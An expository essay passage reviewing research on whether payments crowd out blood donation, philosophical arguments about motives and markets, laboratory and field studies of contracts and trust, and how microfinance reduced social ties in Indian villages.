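Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), tested Titmuss's claim about supply in an experiment. Working with a blood centre in Gothenburg, they invited 262 students who were not already donors to take the health examination that Sweden requires of new donors. One randomly chosen group would get nothing for it, another would get 50 Swedish kronor (about $7), and a third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity. The table shows how many agreed.

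| | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor or charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 43% | 33% | 44% |
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | about a third | about a third | about a third |

For the students as a whole, the differences could easily be due to chance. Among women, the fall from 52 to 30 per cent was statistically significant, but Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to compare the sexes and warn that their sample was small for that comparison. They think the payment made it harder for women to show that they were generous, and that the charity option made it easy again. Nobody in the second group gave the money as a reason for declining, though people who care about looking generous might not admit that it put them off.

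The experiment bears directly on Arrow's argument because it suggests that an option can exist formally and still be hard to use. Every student in the second group who took the examination also took the money. They were still free to do it for nothing, but perhaps handing cash back to a researcher was awkward. In the third group, where the form had a box to tick for the charity, 29 of the 39 who agreed gave the money away.

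Evidence from real blood drives is much more favourable to rewards. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim reviewed it in *Science* in 2013, and Macis summarised the review on a World Bank blog. The rewards ranged from T-shirts and $5 gift cards to a paid day off work. All but one of the 19 rewards, a free cholesterol test, increased donations, and more valuable rewards had larger effects. Much of this evidence came from the reviewers' own studies. In Italy, a paid day off raised annual donations by 40 per cent, according to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects*. In Argentina, *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, found that only the more valuable rewards worked.

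Goette and Stutzer, who were outside the group, also found that a reward could help. In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, they followed more than 10,000 previous donors for three months. Offering a lottery ticket raised donations, mainly among people who had been less motivated, and donations did not fall afterwards.

These studies also weaken the safety argument. None found that rewards brought in more unusable blood. Macis points out that the rewards usually went to everyone who turned up, so donors rarely had to lie about their health to get one. Macis adds that screening has greatly improved since the 1970s, though less so in poor countries.

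An abstract that Blattman quotes in *Markets in bloody everything* covers nearly 14,000 American Red Cross drives. It attributes a substantial part of the increase in donations at drives with incentives to donors who left neighbouring drives that offered none. A systematic review by Niza and colleagues found that incentives had no effect on the likelihood of donating. *A fair exchange*, an article in favour of compensating kidney donors, counts that result as initial support for Titmuss, but he predicted that incentives would reduce donations, which the review did not find.

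The field studies address a narrower question than the one Titmuss asked, because a T-shirt is not much like a price and donors may well see it as thanks. A recent Belgian trial suggests that how donors see a reward matters a good deal. Red Cross donors in Flanders normally get one coupon worth about $1.50 for giving blood and two for giving plasma, according to the trial's registration, *Small quasi-cash rewards for plasma donations* (2024). Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert (2025), in *Small Quasi-Cash Rewards*, found that one more coupon raised plasma donations by 7.1 per cent a month over six months, while blood donations at the centres fell by 3.3 per cent. The extra $1.50 is very unlikely to have been worth the trip in itself. Survey answers suggested that donors wanted to return a kindness, or took the coupon as a sign that plasma was badly needed. If so, the reward crowded in the motive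 to help.

Places where companies began paying for plasma while blood donors remained unpaid offer a closer test of the disagreement between Arrow and Singer. *The Introduction of Paid Plasma in Canada and the U.S.* reports that unpaid blood donations did not fall in Canada after this change and may have risen slightly, with the same result in American cities. In *Blood Feud*, Jaworski reports a similar pattern in Germany, where plasma donations grew by 12.7 per cent from 2022 to 2023 and blood donations by 2.6 per cent. Jaworski campaigns for paid plasma, and the German figures cannot show how blood donations would have changed without it. Still, the evidence goes against the prediction that a market for plasma drives blood donors away. It doesn't quite address the case of Singer's machine operator, because whole blood in these places still comes from unpaid donors.

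All these studies count donations, which doesn't show why people gave or what giving meant to them. In an American trial that Lacetera, Macis and Slonim report in *Rewarding Altruism?*, offering rewards raised donations overall. But people who received a surprise reward were less likely to give later than people who received none, which suggests that some of them had lost part of their own motivation. The 2013 review of the field evidence concluded emphatically that rewards work, but it also called for more debate about the ethics, in a passage that the blog Market Design reproduced in *Economic rewards to motivate blood donations* (2013).

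The Faculty Lounge's *New Paper* (2026) describes a study of thirteen countries whose blood systems officially rely on unpaid volunteers but reward them with gift cards, tax relief, cash "expense allowances" and, in some places, extra points on a child's school exam. Officials apparently want the blood that rewards bring in without giving up the idea that it is a gift.

### What giving might be worth

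Atiq, in *Why Motives Matter* (2014), argues that losing a motive can be bad even if behaviour stays the same or improves. He begins by showing that motives really differ. Someone with an itch would be just as happy to have a pill remove it as to scratch it. But someone who wants her children to be safe would not be satisfied by a pill that removed her worry, or by a false belief that they were safe. People also have preferences about their own motives. Most would hate to become someone who felt no kindness, even if they still acted the same way.

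Atiq adds that some relationships consist partly of motives. If a friend visits only because you are useful to her, the friendship is over, even if she visits as often as before. He thinks incentives are dangerous here because they work slowly. A motive weakens when people stop practising it, and they notice only after they have become people they would not have chosen to be. He also says incentives do a great deal of good, and he does not conclude that governments should stop using them.

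The argument that payment spoils friendship fits the neighbour who minds a child on Thursdays better than it fits blood donation, because a blood donor never meets the patient. The argument about character still applies to blood, but it depends on payment weakening the motive to give. Atiq took this effect as well established. The blood trials make it look less certain, at least for small rewards.

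Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) relies less on psychology. Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, such as using a hammer, admiring a painting, respecting a colleague or loving a child, and that each way has its own standards of behaviour. Market standards suit things that people merely use. The buyer need not explain why she wants the thing, either side can take its business elsewhere, and once the buyer has paid, they owe each other nothing. Friends who settled up after every favour would be treating each other as suppliers. Anderson also describes goods that citizens share by jointly providing something for whoever needs it. On this view, a national blood service expresses a relationship between citizens, and selling the same blood treats it as something merely to be used, even if donors' feelings stay the same.

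In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre distinguishes goods internal to a practice from external ones. In his example, an adult pays a child in sweets to play chess. While she plays for the sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can. If she comes to enjoy the particular kind of analysis and imagination chess requires, she would defeat only herself by cheating. She could get sweets in many other ways, but she can get the goods of chess only by playing chess or some very similar game. This explains why replacing a practice with an equally good substitute might still cause a loss, since the internal goods disappear along with the practice.

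However, MacIntyre counts farming as a practice but not planting turnips, because a practice has to be complex enough to have standards of excellence that people can extend. Giving blood probably doesn't qualify, since the donor only has to lie on a couch for ten minutes. He does count making and sustaining a community, and Titmuss could say that giving blood is part of that. Hosting guests or helping neighbours raise a child has a better claim to being a practice, because people get better at these things over years and come to see what is good about them by doing them.

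Michael Sandel applies a related idea to markets in general. According to Atiq's summary of *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Sandel holds that people corrupt a good or a practice when they treat it by a lower standard than it deserves. Paying a child to read may get her to read the books but also teach her that reading is a chore. Atiq objects that Sandel has no worked-out theory of what makes one motive higher than another, and that he does not clearly separate judging an outcome from judging the motive behind it. A pint of blood is equally good whether it was given or sold. Sandel also makes a factual prediction that incentives diminish "the spirit of altruism." *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* tested predictions of this kind for vaccine payments and found no such harm.

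### The case for the market

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski answer the argument from meaning in *Markets Without Limits* (2016). They agree that in some societies paying for certain things expresses contempt. But they argue that money has no meaning of its own, and that societies differ over what paying for something expresses. Many nineteenth-century Americans thought life insurance put a price on a husband's death, while their descendants thought a responsible husband would buy it. If a convention makes it insulting to pay for something, and people die because nobody will supply it free, they think people should change the convention.

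When Solow wrote in 1971, Sweden paid for all its blood. Within a working lifetime, by the time of the Gothenburg experiment, Swedish rules forbade paying donors. Hospitals also pay nurses, and few patients conclude from this that their nurses don't care about them.

Conventional meanings can still be important. Insults hurt even though words get their meanings by convention. A donor who gives under today's convention loses something real if it changes, even if her grandchildren would not miss it. Brennan and Jaworski's argument shows that this loss has to be weighed against the disadvantages of keeping the convention, which for some medical goods are very serious. Their argument has less force against Atiq, who is concerned with what people become rather than what their payments express. To answer him, they would have to rely on the evidence about motives.

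Unpaid giving can also be unpleasant. In the American system that Titmuss studied, hospitals commonly charged $30 to $100 a pint but urged patients to repay in blood instead, and many wanted two pints back for each one used. Patients had to ask relatives and friends, who would have found it hard to refuse. In India, according to *Blood Money*, most donations still come from people giving for a particular relative, friend or acquaintance. A patient who has just moved to a new city may not know anyone to ask. A blood bank that paid its donors could supply such patients without making them ask anyone for blood.

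Favours can exclude people for worse reasons. Titmuss observed that givers and recipients might refuse to take part if they knew each other's religion, ethnicity or politics. In Britain they never learned these things, because a national service collected the blood and sent it wherever hospitals needed it. The generosity he admired therefore depended on a large formal organisation. This partly supports his case, since it shows that formal institutions can make room for gifts between strangers. But it also means that an unpaid practice without such an institution may work mainly for well-connected people.

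Unpaid giving often burdens the people least able to refuse, and it does not compensate them. Titmuss attributed about 5 per cent of American blood to "captive" volunteers, mostly soldiers and prisoners, and Solow presumed that parole boards looked kindly on prisoners who gave. In a family or neighbourhood, someone who is often at home or finds it hard to say no may end up looking after everyone's children. A wage would compensate her and give her a polite way to decline. Critics of paid plasma reply that money exploits people who need it, and Titmuss found that poor people bear much of the burden when blood is for sale. TIME reports this criticism, but also notes that the United States, where regular donors can earn hundreds of dollars a month, is one of the few countries that supply enough plasma for their own patients.

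### Telling a valued practice from a cost

Some favours are precious and others are a nuisance, so it is more useful to ask about particular practices. Suppose a substitute gives everybody the same results as the old practice, so that the blood is just as plentiful, safe and cheap, or the sitter just as kind and punctual. Let *V* be the most that a person would give up to keep the old practice anyway. If *V* is positive, she values the practice for something beyond its results. If it is zero, the practice was only a means to her. If it is negative, she would give something up to be rid of it.

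*V* can differ between the two sides of the same favour. The parent might give up $5 a week to keep asking the neighbour instead of using the app, while the neighbour would pay $10 to stop being asked. Surveying only parents would make the practice look valuable. Anyone running the test has to ask the people who do the work and those whom the practice leaves out, privately enough that nobody feels obliged to sound generous. Hours may be a fairer measure than dollars, since a rich family can outbid a poor one.

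As with the vaccine payments, what people do is better evidence than what they say. Free cholesterol tests were among the most popular rewards in surveys of blood donors, but they were the only reward that made no difference in practice. The 29 Swedish students who gave away their 50 kronor made a real sacrifice, though they may have acted more out of concern for sick children, or for their own reputations, than from a belief in unpaid blood. In *Moral NIMBY-ism?*, however, Lacetera and Macis (2018) concluded that most Canadians judge payment for plasma by its consequences, which suggests that few would give up much to keep plasma donation unpaid if patients did equally well either way.

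Individual choices can also mislead, because people usually do favours only when somebody asks. Every family on a street might use the app and still prefer the old habit. The test should therefore measure what people would give up to keep the practice if their neighbours kept it too.

The answer will often differ between parts of the same practice. A parent and a neighbour may both treasure Thursday evenings and hate the dozen messages it takes to arrange them. Anyone deciding which dealings AI agents should stay out of would need to separate the evenings from the messages, because an agent that handled only the messages would save trouble, while one that also priced the evenings might spoil them.

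## Binding contracts and trust in experiments and between firms

Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, found that companies often did not rely on contracts, even though they had money at stake and could turn to lawyers and courts. He interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. He used "contract" to mean careful planning for whatever might go wrong, backed by the possibility of legal action. The businessmen often skipped much of the planning and seldom used the law to settle a dispute.

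Most of the firms had paperwork. A buyer might send an order form with 24 paragraphs of small print on the back, and the seller would accept on its own form, with different small print. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents in the study said that the two forms often conflicted. Buyer and seller usually went ahead anyway, having agreed on little more than the goods and the price. One lawyer was sick of hearing clients say "We can trust old Max" when they had not worked out what they and Max were agreeing to.

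Some businessmen told Macaulay that a detailed contract signals a lack of trust, and that people who sign one do only what it requires. But a supplier who hopes for next year's order has a selfish reason to behave well, so the businessmen may have been relying on assurance as much as trust. They also wrote thorough contracts when a deal was large and unusual. When the Empire State Building changed hands for $65 million, more than 100 lawyers produced a 400-page contract. Interviews cannot show whether contracts weaken goodwill or people who already trust each other don't bother with them, but experiments can come closer to an answer.

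### What people learn from a kept contract

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan's *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002) reports laboratory experiments in which people dealt repeatedly with a partner who could let them down. Some could use binding contracts, while others could use only non-binding ones, which recorded both sides' promises but carried no penalty. The experimenters later took the contracts away and observed whether people would still risk relying on the other person.

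Binding contracts worked well while they were in place, but trust fell sharply once they were removed. Trust held up better among people who had used non-binding contracts. Malhotra and Murnighan explain this by attribution, the cause people assign to someone's behaviour. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers*, the binding contracts seem to have kept people from seeing each other's cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness. The article gives the example of two competitors who agree not to use a cheap manufacturing process that harms the environment. If a court would punish either company for using it, neither learns much about the other when both comply, whereas keeping an agreement that is only a promise gives each some evidence that the other is reliable.

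A little arithmetic shows how much a binding contract can hide. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all suppliers are trustworthy. When nobody enforces anything, trustworthy suppliers deliver good work nine times in ten and the rest do so three times in ten. A buyer who receives good work should then raise her estimate that this supplier is trustworthy from 50 per cent to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 per cent.

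Now suppose that a penalty clause makes both kinds of supplier deliver nine times in ten. Successful deliveries then don't help the buyer tell which kind she has, so her estimate stays at 50 per cent however many orders she places.

In this example the contract stops trust from growing but does not push it below where it began. For the buyer to trust the supplier less than she would trust a stranger, something else has to happen, for example her taking offence at a clause the supplier insisted on. Some fall in trust is almost inevitable when a binding contract ends, because the assurance ends too. The comparison with people who had non-binding contracts is better evidence that binding contracts keep trust from growing, because those people had seen cooperation that they could credit to the other person.

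Robbins (2016) argues that constraints raise people's trust in someone, but only to the extent that people attribute her reliability to the situation. This trust is closer to assurance, which lasts only as long as the constraint.

### Why moderate enforcement can be worst

Courts enforce many contracts only some of the time. In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) argued that this can be worse for trustworthiness than almost no enforcement.

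In their game, one player decides whether to enter a contract and the other then decides whether to perform it. If the first player stays out, each gets 50 cents. If she enters and he performs, each gets $1.50. If he breaches, a random draw decides whether he is liable. If he is liable, she still gets $1.50 and he gets $1.20, because he pays the legal costs. If he is not, he gets $2.50 and she gets 20 cents. The table shows each player's average payoff from a breach.

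| Chance of enforcement | Second player's average if he breaches (performing pays $1.50) | First player's average if he breaches (staying out pays $0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 |

With strong enforcement, breaching pays less than performing, so even a selfish player performs. Breaching is very profitable when enforcement is weak, but a first player who expects a breach earns more by staying out, so she deals only with people she believes are honest. If she can recognise them, honest players get contracts and earn $1.50, while dishonest players earn 50 cents.

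With medium enforcement, the first player gains even from dealing with a partner who is certain to breach, because she gets 85 cents instead of the 50 she would have without a deal. She therefore has no reason to care whom she deals with, and dishonest players earn $1.85 while honest players earn $1.50. With these payoffs, enforcement is medium when its probability is between 23 per cent, above which the first player gains from dealing with a cheat, and 77 per cent, above which the second player no longer gains from cheating.

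Bohnet and colleagues also assume that people gradually adopt whichever disposition earns more. Honesty then becomes more common under weak enforcement and less common under medium enforcement. Strong enforcement doesn't change how common it is, because honest and dishonest players behave alike and earn the same.

To test this, 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard played the game for nine rounds, most of them with a new partner each time. For the first three rounds, the chance of enforcement was 10 per cent (weak), 50 per cent (medium) or 90 per cent (strong), depending on the session. It was 10 per cent in all sessions after that. In the first three rounds, second players performed 86 per cent of contracts under strong enforcement, 51 per cent under weak and 32 per cent under medium. First players entered contracts 93 per cent of the time under medium enforcement but only about half the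 time under weak. Once all sessions had weak enforcement, the share of contracts that second players performed rose from 41 per cent in round 4 to 77 per cent in round 9.

A statistical analysis also linked second players' behaviour to their group's history as the model predicts, but the individual sessions are less consistent. At Berkeley, students who had started with medium enforcement performed 32 per cent of their contracts in the last six rounds, compared with 82 per cent for those who had weak enforcement throughout. At Harvard, the students who had started with medium enforcement performed more, at 88 per cent compared with 65 per cent, though each of these four figures comes from a single session.

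The experiment is also a poor test of the explanation because first players saw how many people in the whole group had performed, but nothing about their own partner. Honest students therefore received no more contracts than dishonest ones, so the success of honest individuals cannot explain why performance rose.

In another session, eight pairs stayed together for all nine rounds. All eight completed their contracts in round 8, but no first player entered in round 9. The prospect of more business had probably given them assurance until then, as it may have done for Macaulay's businessmen.

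### Effort beyond the terms of the contract

In *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025) measured how incentives affect both the work a contract covers and the work it leaves to goodwill. Their experiments involved 500 students at the University of St. Gallen.

One student acted as an employer, offering a wage and naming the effort she wanted on a scale from 1 to 20. The other acted as a worker, who could accept the offer and then choose any effort he liked. Each unit of effort above the first cost him 7 points, and every unit earned her 35. The pair therefore earned the most in total at an effort of 20, but a selfish worker would take the wage and choose 1. In some phases of the experiment the employer could offer only a wage, while in others she could add a fine or a bonus of up to 80 points. That was enough to make a selfish worker supply an effort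 of 12, but any effort above 12 still depended on goodwill.

When the fine or bonus was large enough to make the requested effort worthwhile, workers supplied exactly that effort about three quarters of the time. In most other cases they supplied the minimum. Hardly anyone did more than requested, even at higher wages, although higher wages did bring more effort when there were no incentives. Macaulay's businessmen had complained about this kind of performance to the letter of the contract.

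The next table shows average effort when students met a new partner in each round. Each phase lasted ten rounds.

| Order of phases | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage only throughout | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Incentives, then wage only | 6.3 (incentives) | 1.8 | none |
| Wage only, incentives, wage only | 5.3 | 7.7 (incentives) | 3.0 |

Effort was higher with incentives, but after they ended it fell below the level in groups that had never had them. The shortfall was 2.4 for students who had started with incentives. For those who had first worked for a wage alone, it was half that and could have been due to chance. Some early experience of goodwill may protect against this drop.

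Goodwill produced much more cooperation when the same two students stayed together. By the last phase, pairs who had never used incentives averaged 16.9, well above the 12 that a fine or bonus could enforce. Pairs who had used incentives in the middle phase averaged 12.6. They had started at about that level, so their cooperation had not declined, but it had not grown as it had in the other pairs.

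Much of the damage came through employers, who offered lower wages after a phase with incentives, and workers responded with less effort. Among strangers, workers who had started with incentives were also more likely to do the minimum at any given wage. But those who did more than the minimum still responded to a generous wage about as strongly as before. An employer willing to pay well could therefore revive the exchange, though this was risky with strangers.

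### Agreements that nobody enforces

If enforcement causes the harm, people might do better with an agreement that nobody enforces. In *Norms and Contracting*, Kessler and Leider (2012) tested this in four games. In the simplest, two strangers each chose a number from 0 to 10. Each unit took 2 points from the person who chose it and gave the other person 6. They got 20 points each if both chose 0 and 60 each if both chose 10, but whatever one person chose, the other got more by choosing 0.

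Before choosing, the players could make one of three contracts. A minimum contract forced both to choose at least 1. A handshake contract recorded that both agreed to choose 10, but left them free to do otherwise. A combined contract did both. Cooperative people might be keener on handshakes, which would make handshakes look more effective than they are. So players first said which contracts they would accept, and a random draw then decided which one was available. The main comparisons use only people who accepted all three.

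In this game, the handshake raised the average choice by about 1.6 and the enforced minimum by about 0.7. In all four games, cooperation was between 30 and 90 per cent higher with a handshake than with no contract. Adding an enforced minimum to the handshake raised cooperation in one game, made no clear difference in two and reduced it in one.

Players chose higher numbers partly because they expected their partners to do so. But 30 to 40 per cent of the handshake's effect remained after Kessler and Leider controlled for those expectations, which suggests that people also felt bound by what they had agreed. Depending on the game, between 9 and 20 per cent of players asked for the handshake much less often in later rounds, although they earned less without it. Kessler and Leider suspect that these players no longer intended to keep the agreement and preferred not to make one they would break.

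The handshake was compared with a weak contract, since a minimum of 1 out of 10 enforces very little. The contracts also applied equally to both players, whereas in the St. Gallen experiment the employer set terms for the worker. A mutual minimum gives neither side much reason to feel accused. The results therefore show that an unenforceable promise can be quite effective, and that a mild, shared rule need not undermine it. They do not show how a handshake would compare with a strong contract that one side imposes.

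### Enforcement that makes trust more useful

Researchers who ask whether contracts and trust are substitutes or complements may be asking whether a contract raises or lowers trust, or whether trust does more good when contracts are easier to enforce. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2024) studied the second question in Zurich in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*.

The researchers set up markets in which seven employers and ten workers traded for 15 rounds. Employers offered wages, and workers chose an effort level from 1 to 9 that nobody could enforce. An employer saw only whether the result was good or bad, which depended partly on luck. To vary trust, the researchers showed employers real results from an earlier session. Some saw workers who had responded to high wages with high effort, and others saw workers who had not.

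The researchers also varied enforcement. Under weak enforcement, employers could break their wage promises, and everyone got a new identity number each round. Medium enforcement made the promised wage binding. Strong enforcement also gave people permanent numbers, so an employer could rehire a worker who had done well. Average effort was as follows.

| Enforcement | Employers shown untrustworthy workers | Employers shown trustworthy workers |
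|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Medium | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Strong | 3.3 | 5.5 |

Trust made no difference under weak enforcement. Employers promised high wages but paid what they had promised in only about one transaction in eight, and workers soon stopped responding to promises.

Under medium enforcement, trusting employers offered higher wages. Some workers put in more effort in return, but others did the minimum. High wages lost money on average, so employers gradually cut them and the benefit of trust faded.

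Under strong enforcement, trusting employers could try out a worker at a decent wage, keep him if he did well and then pay him more. Outside the final rounds, 88 per cent of workers on high wages gave an effort of 6 or above. Distrustful employers had the same opportunity but mostly paid too little to find out which workers would respond. Trust and enforcement were complements in this market because employers needed enforcement to profit from trying workers out, which they would only do if they trusted them enough to offer a decent wage first.

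They became substitutes when Bartling and colleagues also let every employer see every worker's results. Distrustful employers then obtained about as much effort as trusting employers had under strong enforcement. Online ratings work similarly, and Kuwabara asks in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* whether they have the same drawbacks as other kinds of enforcement.

Some of the cooperation in Zurich was assurance. Under strong enforcement with trusting employers, effort fell in the last five rounds, and it fell later when the researchers extended the market to 25 rounds. At least some workers who had seemed trustworthy were evidently working to be rehired. The study also measured people's gains from trade, which can rise without any change in their goodwill.

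There is some similar evidence from firms. In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002), Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger surveyed companies that bought information services from outside suppliers. Managers with more customised contracts also reported more open and cooperative relationships, and the combination was associated with better performance. One explanation is that a contract clarifies each side's role, and the two sides get to know each other while negotiating it. But a survey of this kind cannot show whether the contracts or the cooperation came first. A manager who trusts a supplier may give it larger and more complicated jobs, which need longer contracts.

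### When contracts help trust and when they hurt it

Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, distinguishes control clauses, which provide for monitoring a partner or penalising a breach, from coordination clauses, which set out who does what, who must report a delay and how to change the plan. Lumineau also treats distrust as more than an absence of trust. For example, a buyer who expects a supplier to cheat differs from one who has no opinion of the supplier's goodwill.

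This helps reconcile the survey of firms with the experiments. A penalty clause draws attention to cheating and may make a partner wonder why the other side thought it necessary. A clause about reporting delays prevents misunderstandings that either side might take for bad faith. The lawyer who was sick of hearing about old Max wanted his clients to coordinate, but they answered as if he had questioned Max's honesty. The contracts in most of the experiments did little except control, whereas a customised contract for running a company's computers must coordinate a great deal.

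Friendlier wording in a contract may also improve what people think of each other without changing how hard they work. In experiments for *The cognitive and behavioral impact of promotion and prevention contracts on trust*, people saw a partner as more benevolent under contracts framed around goals to achieve than under contracts framed around failures to avoid. In St. Gallen, however, offering a bonus rather than threatening an equivalent fine made no consistent difference to effort.

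It also matters whose behaviour the contract controls. Malhotra and Murnighan's binding contracts controlled the behaviour that might have shown people whom to trust. In Zurich, the contract bound the employer to a wage but left workers free to shirk. Good results were therefore evidence about the worker, and the employer's commitment gave workers a reason to respond. A contract that binds the stronger party can thus give the weaker one a chance to show that it is trustworthy.

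People need a reason to choose their partners carefully, and enough information to do it. In Bohnet and colleagues' model, medium enforcement removes the reason, because dealing with a cheat is still better than not dealing at all. In Zurich, changing participants' identity numbers removed the information. A scheme that compensated people for most breaches while hiding everyone's record would remove both, so people would gain nothing by being trustworthy.

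Finally, the harm in the experiments appeared mainly after contracts had ended, or in the extra effort they did not cover. If a contract covered everything and never lapsed, weaker trust would not reduce the work done, though people might still regret the loss of trust. AI agents might close many of the gaps in contracts, but people would then have fewer chances to see what others do when nothing compels them.

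These conditions are still conjectures because they come from comparing studies that differ in many ways. To test whether it matters whose behaviour the contract controls, an experimenter could run the Zurich market with a binding wage in some groups and a binding level of effort in others, then end both kinds of contract and see which employers still offered good wages.

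## Microfinance and friendship in Indian villages and neighbourhoods

A formal tool can affect people who never chose to use it. When microfinance lenders began working in parts of southern India, social ties there became less common, even between households that were unlikely ever to take a loan.

Microfinance lenders make small loans without collateral to poor people, typically women who meet in groups to repay. Without such a lender, families often turn to friends and relatives for money. Microfinance might weaken these relationships, because borrowers rely on them less or have less to lend after making weekly repayments. It might also strengthen them, if borrowers pass on part of their loans. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2023) studied these effects in two places in *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit Markets*.

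### Fewer ties in Karnataka and Hyderabad

In 2006 a lender called BSS planned to start work in 75 villages in the state of Karnataka. The researchers first surveyed every village, asking people whom they visited, prayed with, borrowed rice or money from and went to for advice. They asked about 12 kinds of dealings and counted two households as tied if their members had any of these dealings with each other. By the end of 2010 BSS had entered 43 of the villages. A crisis in the microcredit industry then halted its expansion, and the other 32 villages still had no microfinance when the researchers returned in 2012.

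At the start, about one in nine possible pairs of households had a tie. Ties became rarer everywhere over the six years, but the fall was about 1.3 percentage points larger in the villages with microfinance, a difference equal to 11 per cent of the starting level. If microfinance had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8 times in 100 (p = 0.077).

In Hyderabad, another lender, Spandana, entered 52 randomly chosen neighbourhoods out of 104 in 2006 and the other 52 two years later. The same crisis ended all its lending in 2010. When the researchers surveyed the neighbourhoods in 2012, the early ones had received about four years of active lending and the late ones about a year and a half. Any given pair of households was 22 per cent less likely to have a tie in the early neighbourhoods than in the late ones (p = 0.062).

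### Households that were unlikely to borrow

Only 18.5 per cent of households in the Karnataka microfinance villages took a loan. If the whole decline had come from ties involving those households, they would have lost nearly half their ties, which Banerjee and colleagues consider implausible.

To see who lost ties, the researchers had to compare similar households in places with and without microfinance. They trained a statistical model to predict who would borrow and used it to label every household a likely or unlikely borrower. In Karnataka, the predictions drew on whether a household included a woman aged 18 to 57, as BSS required, and how closely it was connected to the local leaders whom BSS told about its loans.

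The next table shows the effect of microfinance in Karnataka in percentage points, before adjustment for other differences between households.

| Pair of households | Existing ties that survived | New ties that formed |
|---|---|---|
| Both unlikely to borrow | −5.8 | −2.3 |
| One likely, one unlikely | −4.9 | −1.6 |
| Both likely to borrow | −1.9 | −1.4 |

Without microfinance, 48 per cent of existing ties between two unlikely borrowers survived, so the fall of 5.8 points is substantial. The declines in ties between two likely borrowers could be due to chance. In Hyderabad, ties between unlikely borrowers were also about a fifth to a quarter less common in the early neighbourhoods.

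This is surprising because two households that are unlikely to borrow should have no reason to drop each other. If anything, they should rely on each other more as their borrowing neighbours drift away. In Karnataka, groups of three friends broke up at least as often when none of them was likely to borrow as when some were. Those groups should have survived better if the friendships ended because a mutual friend who had kept the other two together took out a loan.

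Among unlikely borrowers in Karnataka, the survival rate of advice ties fell by 5.0 percentage points, almost as much as that of financial ties (5.2). In Hyderabad, unlikely borrowers reported about 0.4 fewer financial ties each, compared with an average of about four per household. They also reported fewer ties of other kinds, but that difference could be due to chance.

Unlikely borrowers also found it harder to get informal credit. In Karnataka they borrowed less from friends and from self-help groups, in which women lend to one another. In Hyderabad they borrowed less from self-help groups and perhaps from moneylenders, but not less from friends.

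Unlikely borrowers also became worse at smoothing their consumption, which is economists' term for keeping spending fairly steady when income changes. In Hyderabad's late neighbourhoods, a 1,000-rupee fall in income reduced their non-food spending by 58 rupees, compared with 129 rupees in the early neighbourhoods. Likely borrowers showed no detectable change. Banerjee and colleagues do not attribute all of this to lost ties, since borrowers may, for example, have become less willing to help poor neighbours through a common fund.

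The label "unlikely borrower" is imperfect, because some of these households did borrow. In Karnataka, they took on about 480 rupees of extra microfinance debt on average, compared with about 2,270 for likely borrowers. But the results held among pairs in which neither household had joined the microfinance programme.

### An emptier tea shop

Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people socialize without choosing whom they meet. They go to a tea shop or the town square and talk to whoever is there. Friends who meet stay friends, and strangers who meet become friends if both want to. The chance that two people meet depends on how often one goes multiplied by how often the other goes.

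A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *L* be the share of evenings that unlikely borrowers spend at the tea shop on average, and *H* the share for likely borrowers. If one unlikely borrower goes on a share *e* of evenings, her net benefit is

*e* × (0.25 + 0.2*L* + 0.3*H*) − *e*²/2

The 0.25 is her enjoyment of the tea itself. The next two terms are what she gains from the people she meets, and *e*²/2 is the value of the time she gives up, which rises faster the more often she goes. She does best by choosing *e* = 0.25 + 0.2*L* + 0.3*H*. Suppose a likely borrower does best at 0.25 + 0.1*L* + 0.4*H*. If everyone else goes on half of evenings, both expressions equal 0.5, so everyone keeps going half the time.

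After a lender arrives, likely borrowers have weekly repayments to make and less spare cash to lend their friends. Suppose this reduces what an unlikely borrower gains from meeting them from 0.3 to 0.1 and changes nothing else. Her best choice falls to 40 per cent of evenings. But other unlikely borrowers also cut back, so she meets fewer of them and goes even less often. Likely borrowers also find the shop emptier. Attendance settles at the levels in the right-hand column.

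| | Before the lender | After the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings at the shop, unlikely borrowers | 50% | 37% |
| Evenings at the shop, likely borrowers | 50% | 48% |
| Ties per 100 compatible pairs, both unlikely | 25 | 14 |
| Ties per 100 compatible pairs, one of each | 25 | 18 |
| Ties per 100 compatible pairs, both likely | 25 | 23 |

Unlikely borrowers lose the largest share of their ties with each other because they all go out less, even though they like each other as much as before.

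Each unlikely borrower is making a sensible choice, but together they end up worse off than they need to be. If they had all kept going half the time after the lender came, each would have had a net benefit of 0.075. Any one of them could raise hers to 0.080 by cutting back to 40 per cent while the others carried on, but when they all cut back, each ends up with 0.069.

Economists call this kind of effect an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that someone's choice has for other people and that she has no reason to consider. A woman who stays at home weighs the time she saves against the company she misses, but not the company that other people miss because she isn't there. They would lose the same company if she stayed at home because an AI agent handled her errands. The problem existed before the lender came. In the example, everyone would originally have been twice as well off if they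 had all gone every evening, but each person would then have preferred to stay at home one evening in four.

In a real village, microfinance could change several of these numbers at once, and might raise some of them. The model shows that lending to one group can cause other people to lose friendships, but it doesn't show that this happened. The surveys recorded whom people dealt with, not how often they went out. Banerjee and colleagues say their model may not be the right explanation or the only one.

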